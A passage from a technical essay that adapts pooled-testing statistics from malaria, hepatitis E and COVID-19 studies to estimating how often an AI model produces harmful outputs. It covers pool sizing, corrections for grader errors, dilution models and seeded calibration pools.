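| Double | 3.2 | 68% |
| Ten times | 16 | 0.005% |

Pools of 100 outputs give poor estimates when the harm rate is very high or very low. If 10% of outputs are harmful, only about one pool in 38,000 is negative, so all 40 pools in an audit will almost certainly be positive, which shows only that harm is common. If 0.001% are harmful, about one pool in 1,000 is positive, and 96% of 40-pool audits will have no positive pools, though that result still gives a useful upper bound on the harm rate.

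*COVID-19 prevalence estimation by random sampling in population* (Brynildsrud, 2020) reached similar pool sizes by simulation. Brynildsrud sampled between 200 and 5,000 people from a simulated population of 500,000, with pools of up to 200, and repeated each survey 100,000 times. At a prevalence of 0.1%, testing 500 samples in 20 pools of 25 gave nearly the same spread of estimates as 500 individual tests. At 10%, he found pools of up to 15 appropriate, which matches the formula.

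His estimator allows for errors by the test. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, it is

p̂ = 1 − ((Se − x)/(Se + Sp − 1))^(1/k),

where x is again the fraction of positive pools. Saturation shows up here too. If x is greater than Se, the formula has no solution. Brynildsrud gives the example of 200 samples in two pools of 100 with a sensitivity of 95%. The estimate is zero if neither pool is positive and about 0.7% if one is, and it doesn't exist if both are.

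Brynildsrud also found that pooling helps when the test raises false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1% of clean samples and the true rate is 0.1%, only about 9% of positive results are real when samples are tested individually. In pools of 50, about 83% are, because a pool is much more likely than a single sample to contain a real positive but no more likely to raise a false alarm. However, he held both error rates constant at every pool size. A reviewer who reads 50 answers has 50 chances to wrongly flag a harmless one, so this benefit may not apply to text.

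For rare harms, the best pool size is mostly of theoretical interest. At a rate p of 0.01%, it is about 16,000 outputs, far more than a person could read for one verdict. When the pool size k is far below 1.59/p, precision depends almost entirely on the total number of outputs, so 400 pools of 25 are about as informative as 200 pools of 50. The auditor can then choose the pool size that makes the grader fastest and most reliable per output, without worrying about saturation.

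### Pools of several sizes

Saturation matters when the rate could be high. One response is to choose a single compromise pool size. *On the Optimal Configuration of a Square Array Group Testing Algorithm* (2021) describes how to do this for screening programmes that identify cases. For each possible prevalence, it compares the expected number of tests at a given pool size with the number at the best size for that prevalence, and treats the difference as a loss. This uses more tests than necessary when the prevalence is stable and known, but it suits an epidemic in which the prevalence changes faster than anyone can measure it.

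A single pool size works well for estimating harm rates across one order of magnitude, but poorly across two. If the auditor knows only that the rate is between 0.1% and 1%, pools of about 390 outputs keep at least 49% of the maximum possible information anywhere in that range. If the range is 0.01% to 1%, the best compromise is about 650 outputs per pool, which keeps only 10% in the worst case.

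Another response is to mix pool sizes. Suppose an auditor divides 40 verdicts equally among pools of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 outputs. The next table shows how many of the ten pools of each size will be positive on average if the grader makes no mistakes. The last two columns give the standard error for this design and for 40 pools of 100, calculated from the Fisher information and expressed as a share of the true rate.

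| Harm rate | Size 1 | Size 10 | Size 100 | Size 1,000 | Error, mixed sizes | Error, 40 pools of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.0 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 36% | No estimate |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 10 | 38% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 38% | 51% |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 97% | Over 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Over 100% | Over 100% |

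For harm rates between 0.1% and 10%, one of the four pool sizes is always close to its best, and the error hardly changes. However, most of the other 30 verdicts add very little information. At 1%, the mixed design has almost twice the error of 40 pools of 100. Below 0.1%, the design's 11,110 outputs are too few. At a harm rate of 0.001%, nine such audits in ten would contain nothing harmful, and the rule of three would put the harm rate in those audits below 0.027%.

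To combine the sizes into one estimate, let n_j be the number of pools of size k_j and x_j the number of those that are positive. The maximum likelihood estimate is the p that solves

Σ x_j k_j / (1 − (1 − p)^(k_j)) = Σ n_j k_j.

The right-hand side is the total number of outputs. A computer solves the equation by trial and error. If the positives are none of the single outputs, one pool of ten, six pools of 100 and all ten pools of 1,000, the estimate is 0.92%. Nearly all of the information behind this estimate comes from the pools of 100. The pools of 1,000 contain 90% of the outputs but contribute almost nothing at this rate, so a reviewer who had to read every output would waste most of their time.

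Mixing pool sizes also helps when the grader's error rates are unknown. *Optimal group testing designs for estimating prevalence with uncertain testing errors* (2017) addresses how to choose the pool sizes, and the number of pools of each size, that best estimate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. Each size yields one observed share of positive pools, so estimating three unknowns requires at least three sizes. When harm is rare, very small pools are nearly all clean, so the share the grader flags is close to its false alarm rate. Very large pools nearly all contain something harmful, so the share flagged is close to the grader's sensitivity. With those two rates estimated, the pools in between can be used to estimate the harm rate.

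An auditor could thus, in principle, correct for a grader's mistakes without any confirmed answers, but only if each error rate is the same for all pool sizes. If the grader misses more in larger pools, an auditor with only three pool sizes can't tell whether a low share of positives among the large pools means the grader is poor at all sizes or only at large ones. Dilution is this kind of error, so seeded pools are a safer way to measure it.

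### Changing the size after a first round

The mixed design wastes verdicts because it fixes every pool size in advance. An auditor who can wait for results may do better with two rounds. The first tests a few pools of each size to find the rough scale of the harm rate, and the second uses the remaining verdicts on pools near the best size for that rate.

Suppose the auditor again has 40 verdicts and the true rate is 1%. A first round of 12 verdicts, three at each pool size, gives an estimate with a standard error of about 69% of the rate, so the estimate will often be wrong by a factor of two. If it happens to be right, the auditor uses the other 28 verdicts on pools of about 159, and the two rounds together have a standard error of about 22% of the rate. If the first estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the combined error is 24% to 26%. An auditor who knew the rate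 from the start could get 20%, and the mixed design gives 38%.

Because oversized pools lose so much information, the auditor should use smaller pools in the second round than the formula suggests. If the first estimate was right, halving the calculated size loses a fifth of that round's information. If the true rate is four times the first estimate, the halved pools still keep about two thirds of the best possible information, while pools of the calculated size keep only about a tenth. The equation for mixed sizes also works for the combined results of both rounds, but intervals calculated without accounting for how the auditor chose the second size are only approximate, especially after so few verdicts.

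Laboratories more often change pool sizes to find the infected people. *Group testing with nested pools* (2020) analyses a scheme that repeatedly splits positive pools into smaller ones and tests those, until it reaches individuals. In the most efficient version, pools shrink by a factor of about three at each stage. Brynildsrud simulated a simpler scheme that cuts positive pools in half. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 40 tests were enough to diagnose all 500 people in 97.5% of his simulated surveys, compared with 20 tests for the prevalence estimate alone.

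Splitting positive pools also improves the estimate, and Brynildsrud notes that the extra results bring its precision close to that of individual testing. That is a good reason for a laboratory with a limited number of swabs to split, but a developer with millions of logged outputs has less reason to. When few pools are positive, most of the positive ones contain one harmful output, and splitting them mainly shows which output it is. When nearly all pools are positive, testing new outputs in smaller pools is as informative about the rate as splitting the old pools. The developer should therefore estimate the rate from pools of new outputs, and split positive pools only to find the harmful outputs.

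## Pooled malaria tests checked against individual tests

Cleary and colleagues' coronavirus estimates came mostly from simulation, and their laboratory check used only 24 positive swabs. *Novel application of one-step pooled molecular testing and maximum likelihood approaches* (Shah, Chebore and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger check in western Kenya. The researchers tested 4,670 blood samples both individually and in pools of five, so they could compare each pooled estimate with a count of the infections.

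The samples were spots of blood dried on filter paper, collected in October 2013 from people who had just tested negative on a rapid malaria test. Some of them still carried infections too light for the rapid test to detect. PCR can find these infections, but it costs more and takes more laboratory time. The laboratory cut two disks from each spot. One disk went into an individual PCR test, and the other went into a pooled test with disks from four other people, chosen at random from the same area. The researchers treated the individual results as correct.

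By that standard, 463 of the 934 pools contained at least one infected sample. The pooled test detected 345 of them, a sensitivity of 74.5%. It gave false positives for eight of the 471 uninfected pools, a specificity of 98.3%. The infections it missed were mostly light, with a geometric mean of 14 parasites per microlitre, compared with 49 in the pools it detected. The test generally detected pools with several infected samples more easily than pools with one.

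Losing a quarter of the positives is a lot for pools of only five, and dilution may not be the main reason. The laboratory dissolved the DNA in the same final volume whether it came from one disk or five, so DNA from an infected sample should have been about as concentrated in a pool as on its own. Either of two changes in how the laboratory processed the pools could have lost DNA: it used only twice the usual amount of the solution that breaks open cells for five times as much paper, and it added a cleaning step.

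### Correcting for a test that makes mistakes

An ordinary survey would not include individual results for every sample. To imitate one, Shah and colleagues randomly picked 200 pools as a validation subset and used the individual results for those 1,000 samples to measure the pooled test's error rates. They then estimated prevalence from the other 734 pools. The estimate should match the 13.5% prevalence found by individual tests of the samples in those pools (496 infections in 3,670 samples).

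The pooled test was positive for 273 of the 734 pools, so x, the fraction of positive pools, was 0.372. The basic formula then gives a prevalence of 8.9%, which is about a third too low because the formula counts infected pools that the test missed as clean.

The correction starts from the two ways in which a pool can test positive. It may contain an infected sample that the test detects, which has probability Se × [1 − (1 − p)^k], where Se is the sensitivity. Or it may be clean and cause a false alarm, which has probability (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)^k, where Sp is the specificity. Adding the two gives

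P(positive) = Se − (Se + Sp − 1)(1 − p)^k.

Putting the observed fraction x in place of the probability and rearranging gives

(1 − p)^k = (Se − x) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Taking the kth root of both sides and subtracting the result from 1 gives Brynildsrud's estimator. In the validation subset, sensitivity was 79.6% and specificity was 98.0%, so the right-hand side of the equation is (0.796 − 0.372)/0.776, or 0.546. Its fifth root is 0.886, so the corrected estimate is 11.4%. The formula gives a negative rate if x is below the false alarm rate, 1 − Sp, which could easily happen by chance in an audit of a very safe model.

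Finally, Shah and colleagues averaged the 11.4% with the 14.1% that individual tests had found in the validation subset. They weighted each estimate by one over the square of its standard error (inverse-variance weighting). Both standard errors were about 1.1 percentage points, so the weights were nearly equal and the average was 12.8%.

| Estimate | Prevalence | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
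| Individual tests on the 3,670 samples | 13.5% | 12.4–14.7% |
| Basic pooled formula | 8.9% | 7.9–9.9% |
| Corrected, treating the error rates as exact | 11.4% | 9.9–12.9% |
| Corrected, allowing for uncertainty in the error rates | 11.4% | 9.2–13.6% |
| Corrected, then averaged with the validation subset | 12.8% | 11.2–14.3% |

### Why a gap remained

Most of the gap between 11.4% and 13.5% came from chance variation in the validation subset. The published totals imply that the pooled test detected 78 of the 98 positive pools in that subset (80%), but only 267 of the 365 positive pools in the rest of the study (73%). A difference of that size could easily occur by chance in a sample of 98. With the actual error rates for the 734 pools, the correction would have given about 12.9%.

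The rest of the gap comes from how the infected samples were distributed among the pools. If the 496 infected samples had been scattered at random over the 734 pools, about 379 pools would have contained at least one. Only 365 did, because slightly more of the infected samples shared a pool than expected by chance. Correcting for test errors can't close this part of the gap, since even a perfect test would have found only 365 positive pools. Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy that publishes calculators for pooled surveys, warns that this kind of clustering can bias an estimate substantially. Here it lowered the estimate by about 0.7 percentage points.

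Part of the clustering came from differences between the three study areas, where prevalence ranged from 10.9% to 18.4%. Even allowing for those differences, random allocation should have spread the infections over about 481 of the study's 934 pools, but they fell in only 463. Chance would seldom produce so large a shortfall. The reason is unclear, because the researchers assigned samples to pools at random within each area.

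The weighted estimate of 12.8% doesn't fix either problem. It is closer to the true rate because half its weight comes from individual tests on another thousand samples, which happened to have a slightly higher infection rate.

### What the pools saved

Shah and colleagues report that pooling, including the validation subset, cost 52% less than testing all 4,670 samples individually ($10,910 in materials instead of $22,509). This comparison favors pooling because it ignores that the pooled estimate was less precise. The same $10,910 would have paid for about 2,260 individual tests, with a standard error of about 0.72 percentage points, slightly lower than the weighted pooled estimate's 0.79. Those tests would also have taken about 370 hours of staff time, compared with 613 for pooling.

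The materials for testing a pool of five cost $6.52, against $4.82 for a single sample, which is close to the ideal of one price for any pool size. Labour increased much more, from ten minutes of hands-on work for a single sample to about 29 for a pool, partly because somebody still had to cut a disk from each of the five spots. Pooling fifty AI outputs involves similar work, because the reviewer still has to read each one.

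Uncertainty about the error rates removed most of the remaining advantage. At 13.5% prevalence, an error-free test on a pool of five would be as informative as 3.7 individual tests. But when the analysis included uncertainty about the error rates, the 734 pools gave an interval about as wide as the 1,000 individual tests in the validation subset did, at nearly the same cost.

Pooling can save much more when harms are rare, because it then loses little information. But a randomly chosen validation subset works badly at a harm rate of 0.1%. Of 200 random pools of 50, only about ten would contain a harmful output, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Someone would also have to judge 10,000 outputs individually to find those ten pools. Seeded pools avoid both problems, because the auditor decides how many of them contain a harmful output.

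Stricter goals require much larger validation studies. Haber and colleagues simulated a laboratory that wanted to choose a pool size of up to ten samples and be 95% sure that its sensitivity was above 95%. At 5% prevalence, if sensitivity fell by two percentage points with each sample added to a pool, validation required 31,679 people and 92,789 tests. Pooling would save tests overall only in a population of more than about 147,000. The Kenyan validation was small because it covered one pool size and aimed only to estimate that size's error rates.

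### Using the wrong error rates

Many surveys take their error rates from a manufacturer or earlier research instead of running a validation study. If those rates are wrong for the new setting, the corrected estimate is biased no matter how many pools the survey tests. Zhang and colleagues named this "mis-substitution bias" in 2014.

In the Kenyan data, pooled sensitivity was 79.2% in Asembo, where malaria was least common, and 69.6% in Karemo, where it was most common. Individual tests in Karemo found a prevalence of 18.4%. The pooled estimate for Karemo is 18.7% when calculated with Karemo's own error rates, but about 16% with Asembo's, even though the areas were neighbours and the same laboratory used the same procedure for both. Measuring a grader's error rates on one AI model's outputs and applying them to the next model's is riskier than applying Asembo's error rates to Karemo.

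Mistakes about sensitivity and specificity have different effects. When positives are rare and few pools contain one, the equation for the probability of a positive pool is approximately

P(positive) ≈ (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)kp.

The first term is the false alarm rate, which stays the same however low p is. Overstating the specificity therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the estimate, and that amount can be many times the true rate. Overstating the sensitivity only lowers the estimate in proportion. If a grader catches 90% of harmful pools and the analyst assumes 100%, the estimated harm rate is about a tenth too low.

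Guha, Guha and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Application of pooled testing in estimating the prevalence of COVID‑19*, found the same asymmetry. In one of their cases, 1% of people are infected, and the test detects every infection but also flags 10% of healthy people. Testing people individually and taking the results at face value would give an estimate of 11%. Testing them in pools of four, then individually retesting everyone in a positive pool, would give about 2%, because a healthy person counts as infected only if the pool tests positive and the retest is also wrong.

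Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter more when most pools are positive, and Ausvet warns about this for high prevalences and large pools. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% judges pools of 50. If the analyst assumes a sensitivity five percentage points too high or too low, the correction formula gives an estimate of 0.095% or 0.106% for a true harm rate of 0.1%, and 4.1% or 7.4% for a true rate of 5%.

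### One false alarm per pool, or one per output

Test errors can strengthen the case for pooling. *Optimal group testing designs for estimating prevalence with uncertain testing errors* cites 2012 work by Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who studied rare events in language models), who determined when pooling does better than individual testing if the test is imperfect. Pooling can do better even when both methods use the same number of samples. As in Brynildsrud's example, this depends on a pool being no more likely than a single sample to cause a false alarm.

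Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are harmful and that a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If it grades outputs one at a time, it flags about 1.1% of them. If it grades pools of 50, and each clean pool still has only a 1% chance of a false alarm, it flags about 5.3% of pools, most of which contain a harmful output. An analyst who wrongly assumed that there were no false alarms would estimate a harm rate of 1.2% from the individual results and 0.12% from the pooled results.

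Now suppose instead that each harmless output in the pool has its own 1% chance of a false alarm. A pool gets a no only if none of its 50 outputs triggers a yes. With f for the false alarm rate per output and s for the sensitivity per output,

P(yes) = 1 − (1 − f − (s − f)p)^k.

With the same numbers, about 42% of pools get a yes, compared with 39.5% if the model did no harm. The audit must detect harm from this difference of less than three percentage points, but a harmless model would show about the same difference if the false alarm rate were 1.1% per output instead of 1.0%.

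The next table shows how much work an audit would need to get a standard error of one third of the harm rate, assuming the auditor knows the error rates exactly.

| Design | Share of verdicts that are yes | Verdicts needed | Outputs examined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single outputs | 1.1% | 122,000 | 122,000 |
| Pools of 50, false alarms once per pool | 5.3% | 250 | 12,700 |
| Pools of 50, false alarms on each output | 42% | 3,200 | 162,000 |

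When false alarms occur once per pool, pooling reduces the number of outputs examined almost tenfold, so it would save time even if reviewers spent as long on each output in a pool as on one reviewed alone. When false alarms occur on each output, pooling requires more outputs than single review, so it saves time only if reviewers spend at least a quarter less time on each.

Confusing the two patterns would make an audit's estimate badly wrong. If false alarms occur on each output but the analyst corrects for a 1% false alarm rate per pool, the estimated harm rate is 1.2%, twelve times the true rate. The estimate for a harmless model would be 1.1%.

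The Kenyan study doesn't show which pattern is typical, even for laboratory tests. A contaminated tube or a machine fault would cause one false alarm regardless of how many samples were in the tube. But the eight false alarms could also have been real infections that the individual tests missed, and a pool with more samples is more likely to contain a missed infection.

No published study appears to have measured whether people who read AI outputs raise false alarms once per pool or on each output, so this has to be inferred. Their false alarms probably arise mostly on each output, because a reader usually says yes in response to something in a particular text, such as a dark joke or a novelist's question about poisons. Skimming may reduce false alarms, because a hurried reader notices only blatant cases, but that reader would also miss more real harm. Some errors, such as clicking the wrong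 button, happen once per pool. An AI grader that reads the whole batch and gives one answer could follow either pattern.

With little extra work, a developer can check whether false alarms occur once per pool or on each output by giving graders ten pools of 50 outputs already confirmed as harmless. A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate will usually flag none of the pools if the rate applies per pool, and about four if it applies per output.

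If each output carries its own risk of a false alarm, a second reading can remove many false alarms. The reviewer marks the output that prompted each yes answer, and a colleague judges that output alone. In the example, this adds only about one reading for every two pools. If the colleague has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, false alarms on clean pools drop from 39.5% to 0.5%, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. But two people who read the same ambiguous joke are likely to make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

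## Hepatitis E pools and the confusion of rate with sensitivity

The malaria test in Kenya missed a quarter of the infected pools when each pool held five samples. Blood services often use much larger pools. In *Hepatitis E virus blood donor NAT screening*, Vollmer, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) tested 10,141 German donations for hepatitis E virus, both individually and in pools of 96. The individual tests found 17 infected donations. The pooled tests found eight, after each donation in the positive pools was retested to identify the infected ones.

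Seven of the 122 pools were positive. With an average of 83 donations per pool (some pools must have been smaller than 96), the basic formula gives an infection rate of 0.071%, less than half the 0.168% from individual tests. If the 17 infected donations were distributed randomly among the pools, about 16 pools would contain at least one, so the pooled sensitivity would be about 44%.

Dilution probably explains most of the gap between the pooled and individual tests, but it may not explain all of it because the tests used different kits. According to *Hepatitis E virus infections in German blood donors*, the kit used on the pools can detect 4.66 international units of virus per millilitre in an undiluted donation, compared with 18.6 for the kit used on single donations. For one infected donation in a pool of 96, the pool kit's limit rises to 447 units. The donations that only the individual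 tests found all had less than 25.

Donations with so little virus often do not infect the recipient, so a blood service may accept these misses. But in a survey of how common the infection is, the misses lower the estimate.

### Models of dilution

Statisticians have proposed several formulas for how pooled sensitivity falls as positives become a smaller share of the pool. Hwang (1976), in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*, introduced the earliest. For pools of k items and a rate of p, it gives the pooled sensitivity as

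Se(k) = p / (1 − (1 − p)^(k^d)),

where d runs from 0 to 1. When d is 0, the test detects every pool that contains a positive. When d is 1, the sensitivity is the same as that of a reviewer who reads one output from each pool and ignores the rest. For rare positives the formula is close to k^(−d), so a d of 0.05 means that the test detects about 82% of positive pools of 50. Nambiar, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Quantitative Group Testing for Efficient and Accurate qPCR Screening of Pathogens*, call the model elegant but a poor match for real coronavirus measurements.

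Later models use the fraction of positives in the pool, r, which is 0.02 for one positive in a pool of 50. Hung and Swallow's curve, from 1999, is

Se(r) = S r / (r + λ(1 − r)),

where S is the sensitivity for a single positive item and λ sets the amount of dilution. Warasi and colleagues proposed three one-parameter curves in 2017, of which the logistic version is

Se(r) = 1 / (1 + (1/S − 1)e^(λ(1 − r))).

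In both formulas, a λ of zero means no dilution. The next table sets the parameters so that all three models give a sensitivity of 76% for one positive in a pool of ten. The table assumes positives are rare and S is 99%, except in Hwang's model, which fixes S at 100%.

| Pool size, with one positive | Hwang | Hung and Swallow | Warasi, logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| 10 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
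| 50 | 63% | 38% | 70% |
| 200 | 54% | 13% | 69% |

The models predict nearly the same sensitivity for small pools but very different sensitivities for large ones. An auditor who measured a grader's sensitivity on pools of ten could therefore badly misjudge it for pools of 50. Real tests needn't follow any of these curves. *Modified Dorfman procedure for pool tests with dilution* (Jaszkiewicz, 2020) cites laboratory estimates of sensitivity for the coronavirus of 99% for undiluted samples, and 93%, 91% and 81% for one positive in pools of 5, 10 and 50. A one-parameter curve did not fit these figures well, so Jaszkiewicz added a second term that grows with the pool size.

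### Two explanations for the same pools

An auditor generally can't estimate both the harm rate and the pooled sensitivity from the pooled verdicts, because a higher rate with a lower pooled sensitivity can fit the results just as well. Yang and Hong (2026) show this in *Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve*.

For example, if the harm rate is 0.1%, a pool of 50 contains at least one harmful output with probability 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.88%. A grader with a pooled sensitivity of 80% and no false alarms will flag 3.90% of all pools. If the harm rate is 0.2%, 9.53% of pools contain a harmful output, and a grader with a pooled sensitivity of 41% and no false alarms will flag 3.91%. Either way, an audit of 1,000 pools should find about 39 positives. If the second grader's sensitivity were 40.98%, the two shares would be identical, and an auditor could not distinguish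 the two cases with any number of pools.

For rare harms, the share of positive pools is approximately Se × k × p. The auditor knows k, so they can use the verdicts to estimate the product of sensitivity and harm rate, but not either one separately. The correction that Shah and colleagues used for malaria would give a harm rate of 0.1% or 0.2%, depending on which sensitivity the analyst entered. Sensitivity can't be above 100%, so 39 positive pools in 1,000 mean a harm rate of at least 0.08%, apart from sampling error.

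Imperfect sensitivity distorts comparisons less than it distorts absolute rates. Yang and Hong find that in regression models relating each person's chance of infection to characteristics such as age, dilution distorts the overall level of infection but not the estimated effects of those characteristics. Similarly, if a new AI model has twice as many positive pools as its predecessor and graders are equally good at catching both models' harms, its harm rate is about twice as high, whatever the sensitivity. But the new model's harmful answers may be subtler. If graders catch them half as often, the new model will appear half as harmful as its predecessor even if the true rates are equal.

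### What can separate rate from sensitivity

Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Yang and Hong look for ways to identify the rate when a laboratory uses Dorfman's procedure, retesting every member of each positive pool. The laboratory then knows roughly how many positives each of those pools contained, which it couldn't learn from the pooled verdict alone. But counts from a single pool size are still consistent with a range of rates unless the analyst assumes something about the dilution curve.

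One reasonable assumption is that the curve is monotone, meaning that adding a positive to a pool never makes the pool less likely to test positive. Suppose somebody reads every output in the flagged pools from the audit of 1,000 pools. At a harm rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 80%, about 38 flagged pools would contain one harmful output and about one would contain two. A harm rate of 0.2% could produce the same counts only if the grader flagged 42% of pools with one harmful output but just 25% of pools with two, which a monotone curve rules out. If the curve is monotone, the higher rate would produce at least 1.9 flagged pools with two harmful outputs, on average, instead of 1.1. The auditor would need more than 10,000 pools to detect this difference reliably.

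Yang and Hong's Proposition 1 relies on pools of different sizes that contain the same fraction of positives. It assumes that pooled sensitivity depends only on this fraction, so that one positive in a pool of five and two in a pool of ten have the same sensitivity, s. If the retests are accurate, the laboratory will find exactly one positive in 5sp(1 − p)^4 of its pools of five, and exactly two in 45sp²(1 − p)^8 of its pools of ten. Dividing the share for pools of ten by the share for pools of five gives

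9p(1 − p)^4.

The unknown sensitivity cancels out, and for rates below 20% the ratio determines p.

This helps little when positives are very rare, because few pools contain two. An auditor using pools of 50 and 100 would have to compare pools of 50 containing one harmful output with pools of 100 containing two. At a harm rate of 0.1%, only about one in 220 of the larger pools contains two harmful outputs, and at 0.01% only about one in 20,000. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within about a third would take roughly ten such pools, so the auditor would need about 2,200 pools of 100, even if the grader flagged all ten. Somebody would also have to read every flagged pool in full.

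The assumption about fractions is also doubtful for text. Suppose a reviewer notices any given harmful output 60% of the time, regardless of pool size. That reviewer will flag 60% of 50-output pools that contain one harmful output and 84% of 100-output pools that contain two. The method would treat those two sensitivities as equal and overestimate the harm rate by about 40%.

Continuous readings give more information than a yes or no. Zenios and Wein (1995), in *Pooled Testing for HIV Prevalence Estimation*, proposed estimating prevalence from the strength of the test's signal, as Cleary and colleagues later did with viral quantities. This method still requires measuring how the signal depends on the number of positives. The most direct solution is to measure pooled sensitivity with seeded pools, which Yang and Hong call calibration pools.

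### How much error dilution causes

Yang and Hong also built a statistical model, BADGER, that allows any monotone dilution curve and uses the same curve for all pool sizes. They tested it on simulated surveys of 3,000 people, about 8% of them infected, split into 300 pools of five and 150 pools of ten. The simulations covered seven shapes of dilution curve at three levels of severity, plus the case of no dilution, with 200 surveys for each. The table shows the average error in the baseline odds of infection, which are close to the infection rate when infection is uncommon.

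| True dilution | Ignoring dilution | Logistic curve | BADGER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | +4% | +7% |
| Mild | −9% | +1% | +4% |
| Moderate | −24% | −2% | +1% |
| Severe | −41% | −7% | −4% |

Modelling dilution is clearly better than ignoring it when dilution is moderate or severe, but the choice of model matters much less. BADGER estimated the dilution curve more accurately than the best one-parameter model in 11 of the 21 settings with dilution, tied in six and did worse in four. If there is no dilution, modelling it makes the estimate slightly too high.

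Yang and Hong then simulated a pooled survey using real infection data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey had tested 6,790 people individually for hepatitis E antibodies in 2017–2018, and 7.9% were positive. Yang and Hong randomly assigned these people to 679 pools of five and 339 pools of ten, leaving a few out. In the harsher scenarios, a pool tested positive if its average antibody level was above a threshold, so pools of five with one positive person tested positive only about 60% of the time.

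Ignoring dilution reduced the estimated baseline odds by a factor of up to 1.96. For a man of average age, the estimated chance of having antibodies would fall from about 5.1% to 2.7%. Under the threshold rule, BADGER overestimated the odds by 13% to 15% and the logistic model by 17% to 19%, because neither could reproduce the true dilution curve. Yang and Hong conclude that calibration pools would remove the remaining error. Since they simulated the dilution, their figures measure the error that a given amount of dilution would cause, not how much dilution occurs in real hepatitis tests.

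A laboratory might want to check for dilution before correcting for it, but Yang and Hong's test often misses mild cases. The test uses a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without dilution. It never found strong evidence of dilution in surveys that had none. But when dilution was mild, for six of the seven curve shapes, it found strong evidence of dilution in only 1% to 2% of surveys and strong evidence *against* it in 55% to 72%. The default settings assume that any dilution is likely to be severe, so mild dilution looks more like none. With different settings, the test no longer found strong evidence against dilution for those shapes when it was mild, but it still detected it in only 3% of surveys.

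Ignoring mild dilution matters little in small pools, where it lowered the estimated odds by only 9% on average. Ignoring dilution matters more in audits of rare harms, because nearly every harmful pool contains just one harmful output. An uncorrected estimate is then approximately the true harm rate multiplied by the sensitivity for a single harmful output among dozens of harmless ones.

### Seeding pools with harmful outputs

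To measure that sensitivity, an auditor can take outputs that careful reviewers have confirmed as harmful and put each one at a random position in its own pool with 49 ordinary outputs. The auditor then mixes these seeded pools with the ordinary ones and doesn't tell the graders which are which. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 98% of harmful pools of 50 contain exactly one harmful output, so there is little need to seed pools with two or more.

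Graders may flag a seeded pool because of a false alarm, or because one of its ordinary outputs is also harmful. They should therefore mark the output that made them flag a pool, and the auditor should count a seeded pool as detected only if the graders marked the planted output. The seeded pools should be the same size as the ordinary ones, because the dilution models extrapolate so differently from one pool size to another.

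If the pooled sensitivity is s and the auditor seeds m pools, the standard error of the measured sensitivity, as a share of s, is √((1 − s)/(sm)). The number of seeded pools needed rises quickly as sensitivity falls:

| Pooled sensitivity | Seeded pools for a 10% error | Seeded pools for a 5% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 11 | 44 |
| 80% | 25 | 100 |
| 60% | 67 | 267 |
| 40% | 150 | 600 |
| 20% | 400 | 1,600 |

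A 10% error in the sensitivity is usually acceptable. If an audit finds ten positive pools, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 32% of the harm rate. Including the error in the sensitivity raises the total to only 33%, because the squares of the errors add up. For a fixed number of verdicts and a harm rate of 0.1%, the combined error is smallest with about one seeded pool for every ten ordinary pools when the sensitivity is 80%, and about one for every six when it is 40%.

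Another way to measure misses is to check some items individually. *A comparison of group testing architectures for COVID-19 testing* (2020) recommends testing a small share of people individually every day and comparing the false negative rate with that of the pooled tests. For rare harms, this is as wasteful as checking a randomly chosen validation subset, because nearly every item checked is harmless.

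Rechecking negative pools is inefficient for the same reason. *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling* (Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2021) describes a Jerusalem laboratory that retested 1,109 samples from 139 negative pools and found one infection. The paper reports that 99.91% of the negative results were correct, but the sensitivity could be much lower. The laboratory found 1,993 infections and had about 106,600 samples in negative pools of eight. If one in 1,109 of those samples was infected, it missed about 96 infections, for a sensitivity of 95%. Because the retests found only one infection, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 79% to almost 100%. Twenty-five seeded pools would give an interval of similar width with far less work.

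If the seeded pools show that graders miss a lot, the auditor can have them read the negative pools again. Jaszkiewicz proposes retesting negative pools in this way for coronavirus. If each test detects 81% of positive pools and the errors are independent, two tests detect 96% and three detect 99%. He calculates that at a prevalence of 0.1%, testing negative pools up to five times would take 22% as many tests as individual testing and add at most 1% to the number of missed infections. Laboratories can make the errors more nearly independent by taking fresh material from each sample. Reviewers have to reread the same text, and a passage subtle enough to fool one reviewer will often fool the next.

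### Why planted harms may be too easy to find

Seeded pools give the right correction only if the planted outputs are about as hard to spot as the harmful outputs in real traffic. Nguyen, Aprahamian and colleagues (2019) give an example from HIV testing in *A methodology for deriving the sensitivity of pooled testing*. For one infected sample in a pool of 16, they assume a sensitivity of 88% when the infection is very recent and the blood contains little virus. Averaged over the whole course of infection, their model gives 99.26%. A laboratory that seeded its pools only with well-established infections would measure a miss rate below 1%, even if most of the infections it needed to find were very recent and it was missing 12% of those.

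Confirmed harmful outputs are likely to be more blatant than most, because somebody has already noticed them. Suppose half of a model's harmful outputs are blatant, with a 95% chance of detection in a pool, and half are subtle, with a 25% chance. The true pooled sensitivity is 60%. If the auditor seeds new pools with harmful outputs from pools that graders flagged earlier, 79% of the planted outputs will be blatant, and the measured sensitivity will be about 80%. Using that figure to correct the harm rate will make the estimate about a quarter too low.

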